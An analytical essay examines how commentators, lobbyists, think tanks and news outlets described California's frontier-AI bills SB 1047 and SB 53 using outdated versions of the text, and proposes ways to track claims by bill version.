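The last error matters most because a client planning a $150 million training run could have concluded that a missing document might cost it $15 million, even if nothing else went wrong. A note on the latest text can evidently still contain parts of older versions, perhaps because lawyers often start a new summary from an old one.

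### A fresh reading for each version

Zvi Mowshowitz reread the bill for each long post he wrote about it. In May he answered objections to the spring text, in June he went through the 5 June changes clause by clause, and in August he published a guide to the amended bill.

Mowshowitz's May answers would have misled a reader in late August on most of the details, because they describe the performance test, the limited duty exemption and the perjury clause, and do not mention the cost floor. They were still right that no state office had to approve a model before its release. Mowshowitz also told readers that the shutdown duty did not cover open models that other people had downloaded. That reading was doubtful when he wrote it, because the definition then covered copies held by "a person".

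In the June post, Mowshowitz printed the old and new wording together. He included changes that short summaries tend to omit, such as developers no longer having to report safety incidents involving copies outside their control. He ended by asking who would "continue to express concerns that are now invalidated".

His own corrections also went out of date. He called the claim that the shutdown duty was still a problem for open models "Obvious Nonsense". That was fair on 6 June and again in late August, but too confident for the two months in between, when the Assembly's ambiguous rewrite was the current text.

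Mowshowitz's August guide was the best of these sources for someone reading in late August. He took his list of amendments from someone else's summary after reading the bill and deciding that the summary was accurate. He gave a short version and a long one that quotes the clauses, so readers can check the short version against the long one.

The short version has mistakes that the longer parts correct. It says the state could fine developers if their violation led to a critical harm, but the list of amendments correctly gives the condition as any actual harm or an imminent risk. It also says the Board of Frontier Models would adjust the compute thresholds, while the section on definitions correctly assigns that job to the Government Operations Agency.

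Mowshowitz warned that words deleted from the bill looked like normal text once he pasted them, and asked readers to point out any he had missed. Some remained, as in his quotation of the shutdown definition, which requires a developer to be able to stop "any all of the following". The California Legislature's enrolled text has only "all", which closed a loophole in the June wording.

This method takes a lot of work because the writer has to go through the whole bill every time. It also leaves the old posts online. The May post begins with a link to his earlier coverage, which doesn't help a reader who needs the later coverage.

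### Correcting or flagging an old post

When the Assembly removed the limited duty exemption from the bill, Ryan Greenblatt added a bracketed note near the top of his assessment to say so, and explained in a comment why he regretted the removal. He left the original text below the note, so readers could still see what he had thought of the spring version.

But the exemption was the only amendment he marked. The rest of the post still includes the performance test and an assurance that people who fine-tune another company's model have nothing to worry about. He also recommends dropping the performance test and limiting how much fine-tuning a derivative can have had, both of which the legislature did on 5 June. A reader in late August would have thought these proposals were still pending. The visible correction may have made this worse, because a page with one recent edit looks as if someone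 is keeping it up to date.

Dean Ball left his February post unchanged. In his August post, he recommended the earlier one as background but warned that "many specific provisions of SB 1047 have changed since this piece was written". The warning doesn't identify which provisions changed, and readers who find the February post through a search won't see it.

In his August post, Ball correctly reported that developers had to take reasonable care, publish a redacted safety plan and undergo yearly audits, but he was confusing about the regulator. He introduced his main criticisms by predicting that the Frontier Model Division "will be a political economy nightmare", and explained only in the next part that the Division survived "in all but name". Someone who stopped reading in between would have thought the office was still in the bill.

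Legislative staff have a simpler habit of stating which version of a bill they are analyzing. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) has the line "Version: March 20, 2024" directly under the bill number. If all of these client notes and blog posts had carried such a line, a reader in August would have known at once to look for something newer.

### Brookings sorts the claims

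Brookings published its article on 27 September, two days before the veto and too late to help anyone during the votes in August. The article examined claims about four subjects: how sure developers had to be that a model was safe, perjury, the kill switch and which developers the bill covered. For each subject, Brookings took a claim, found the text that was current when the critic made it, and described what the amendments did to the clause.

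Brookings compared each claim with the bill's text at the time, which is better than comparing every claim with the final bill. It found that the Caltech researchers were wrong about the version they were criticizing, but it hesitated over Fei-Fei Li's claim because the July wording was unclear. It also separated misrepresentations from policy disagreements and from real defects in earlier drafts.

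But it has no category for a statement that was once true but became outdated. It gives no dates for several of the claims it quotes, which makes them hard to test, and it checks only claims by the bill's opponents. It also suggests that false claims helped cause the amendments. That is plausible for the change to reasonable care, but Anthropic had asked for many of the August changes in a letter that described the July text fairly accurately.

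Brookings also made its own mistake about the bill's history, writing that the bill originally defined covered models "based only on how much computing power was used". The spring text also had a performance test. If that test is left out, the June amendment seems to have only added a price condition, and readers would not learn that the bill was once designed to cover smaller models as algorithms improved.

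An editor's note added to the top of the article records Newsom's veto. The text below it still describes the bill as "pending", but the note removes any confusion.

### News reports after the August amendments

The news site Maginative reported on the amended bill shortly before the Assembly vote. Its report quotes a post by Wiener from 16 August and says OpenAI had not commented on the revised bill. OpenAI did so on 21 August, so the report probably appeared between those dates. It correctly describes the August changes, including the removal of the Frontier Model Division and the new condition for penalties.

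Maginative's account of the earlier bill is less accurate. It says "the original bill" covered models costing at least $100 million and required audits, but amendments added the cost floor on 5 June and the yearly audits on 3 July. The reporter apparently treated everything before August as one bill. The simplification is harmless for most readers, but it hides the largest concession critics had won by then and makes anyone who objected in May on behalf of smaller developers look mistaken. Campus Technology's outdated line about NIST was a more serious error.

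Kohler (2024) was more careful in *All Eyes on Sacramento*, a Carnegie Endowment commentary published on 11 September. He attributes the abolished Division to "earlier drafts" and the Attorney General's larger role to "recent amendments". He also correctly writes that penalties were available only in limited circumstances, such as actual harm to a person or property.

Even so, Kohler repeats Li's warning that developers would hesitate to build on models that a shutdown could disable, without mentioning that the legislature rewrote the shutdown clause after she gave it. Elsewhere he writes that amendments limited key requirements to models the developer controlled, but he doesn't connect this with her objection. Reporters have more reason to update their description of a bill before publishing than to update a quotation, because the person did say it. An outdated objection can therefore appear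 in an article that describes the bill correctly. Adding the date of the quotation would largely solve the problem.

### The Chamber of Commerce's status report

CalChamber's final status report for 2024 shows that a lobbying group can keep track of amendments when it wants to. The report lists the bills that mattered most to the California Chamber of Commerce, with its position on each. For at least eleven of them it gives the exact date of an amendment, usually to explain a change of position:

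- The Chamber dropped its opposition to AB 2552, on rat poisons, after amendments of 24 April removed a right for private parties to sue.
- It moved to neutral on SB 1321, on money for job training, because of amendments of 19 August, the same day the Assembly amended SB 1047.
- It took AB 2499, on leave for employees affected by crime, off its list of "job killers" after amendments of 20 May and 6 June, but continued to oppose it.

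The entry for SB 1047 mentions no amendments and omits the cost floor, the reasonable care standard and the removal of the penalty of perjury. Its opening description is close to the final text, including the written safety protocol and the full shutdown requirement. It then adds that developers must "guarantee that no critical harm will ever arise", which no version required.

The Chamber sometimes credited improvements to a bill it still opposed, as it did with AB 2499, so its continued opposition to SB 1047 does not by itself explain why its report left out the amendments. It evidently did not think they were worth recording, although they met several of its complaints. Its members would have learned from the report that the Chamber still objected, but not how much the bill had changed since the spring.

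### Why nobody knows how common outdated objections were

No study seems to have classified statements about SB 1047 by the version of the bill they match. The closest is AGORA, a research archive that classifies AI laws and bills but not claims about them. Without such a study, it is possible to show that particular critics and supporters relied on old text, but not how common this was.

The first step would be easy because LegiScan lists the date of every version. Choosing the statements is harder. Collections such as the one by Brookings consist of claims that somebody already doubted, so the share of errors in them means little. A researcher would need a different kind of sample, for example every letter named in a committee analysis plus a random selection of articles and posts, with supporters included.

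Any assessment of the objections would have to judge each claim separately. Zoe Lofgren's letter of 7 August, for example, mixed outdated, arguable and sound claims, which a single mark for the whole letter would hide. The assessment would also have to count repetitions separately, because ten articles that quote Li are not ten independent readings of the bill.

Two people should code each claim without knowing who made it, because they may be tempted to favour their own side. Their agreement would also need to be corrected for chance. If they agreed on 80 percent of the claims and would have agreed on 40 percent by guessing, the corrected score would be (0.80 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.67, or two thirds of the possible improvement over guessing. That might be about as good as one could expect, because deciding whether an amendment answers an objection takes so much judgement.

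A fair comparison between groups would use claims about the same clause from the same weeks, because a group that spoke mostly in September had more chances to be out of date than one that spoke in May. For example, nobody could make an outdated complaint about the Frontier Model Division before 19 August, since the Division was still in the bill.

### Did people do better with SB 53?

Wiener's next bill on frontier AI, SB 53, also changed a good deal before it became law on 29 September 2025. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), it requires the most advanced developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, protect whistleblowers and report serious safety incidents.

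This time, while the legislature was still considering SB 53, *Introducing SB53.info* announced a website with the bill's full text and notes on its political and scientific background. The author supported the bill but kept the site neutral, and also wrote a page of questions and answers that cites the bill's section numbers. Both improve on the sponsors' explanatory page for SB 1047 because readers can compare an explanation with the clause it explains.

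However, the launch post and the answers describe the summer text, and the amendments of 5 September revised much of it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) shows how much the bill changed.

| Provision | Summer 2025 | From 5 September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue that makes a developer "large" | Over $100 million | Over $500 million |
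| Independent audits | From 2030 | None |
| Reports of safety incidents go to | Attorney General | Office of Emergency Services |
| Who can change the definition of a large developer | Attorney General | The legislature, on advice from the Department of Technology |
| Whistleblower protection for contractors | Yes | No |
| Highest penalty | $10 million | $1 million |

The committee's analysis is also the best example of official tracking from either bill. It lists the recent amendments, and its summary of supporters' and opponents' positions includes the warning that "some advocates may not have had time to update their positions". A similar warning in August 2024 would have helped readers of the letters against SB 1047.

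The list covers only changes that narrowed the bill, so it omits a drop in the casualty threshold that broadened it. In its summer analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described a catastrophic risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 100 people. By September the number was 50. The sponsors' overview of August 2024 had a similar gap about when SB 1047's audits would start.

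AI has made it much easier to reread a bill. Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025) is the unedited output of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, which went through SB 53 and indexed its sections by line number. The page is dated 26 August 2025. Ten days later, the legislature merged one of the indexed definitions, "dangerous capability", into another. The date at least lets a reader discover that the index is outdated, and repeating the analysis on the new text would have taken little effort.

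Text from earlier versions still appeared in coverage after the signing. The United States Studies Centre's explainer on the new law, *Landmark laws for AI transparency*, correctly gives the $500 million revenue threshold but also lists fines of up to $10 million and a power for the Attorney General to change who is covered. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* caps penalties at $1 million per violation. The explainer mixes two versions, much as Pillsbury's note on SB 1047 had done a year earlier.

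Recent accounts of SB 1047 mostly follow its final text or are too short for the version to matter. Goodwin calls the bill only "a stricter version of the new law". The United States Studies Centre describes it as an attempt to hold companies liable if their models caused serious harm, which leaves out the safety plans, audits and shutdown duty that applied before any harm. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection correctly gives the compute and cost thresholds and the Board of Frontier Models, but it wrongly describes 10^26 FLOP as a number of operations per second. The bill counted the total operations used in training.

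AGORA's entry also summarises the later text, with its yearly audits and regulatory board, but dates the proposal to 7 February 2024. A researcher who relied on that date would think the first draft required audits, which the legislature added five months later.
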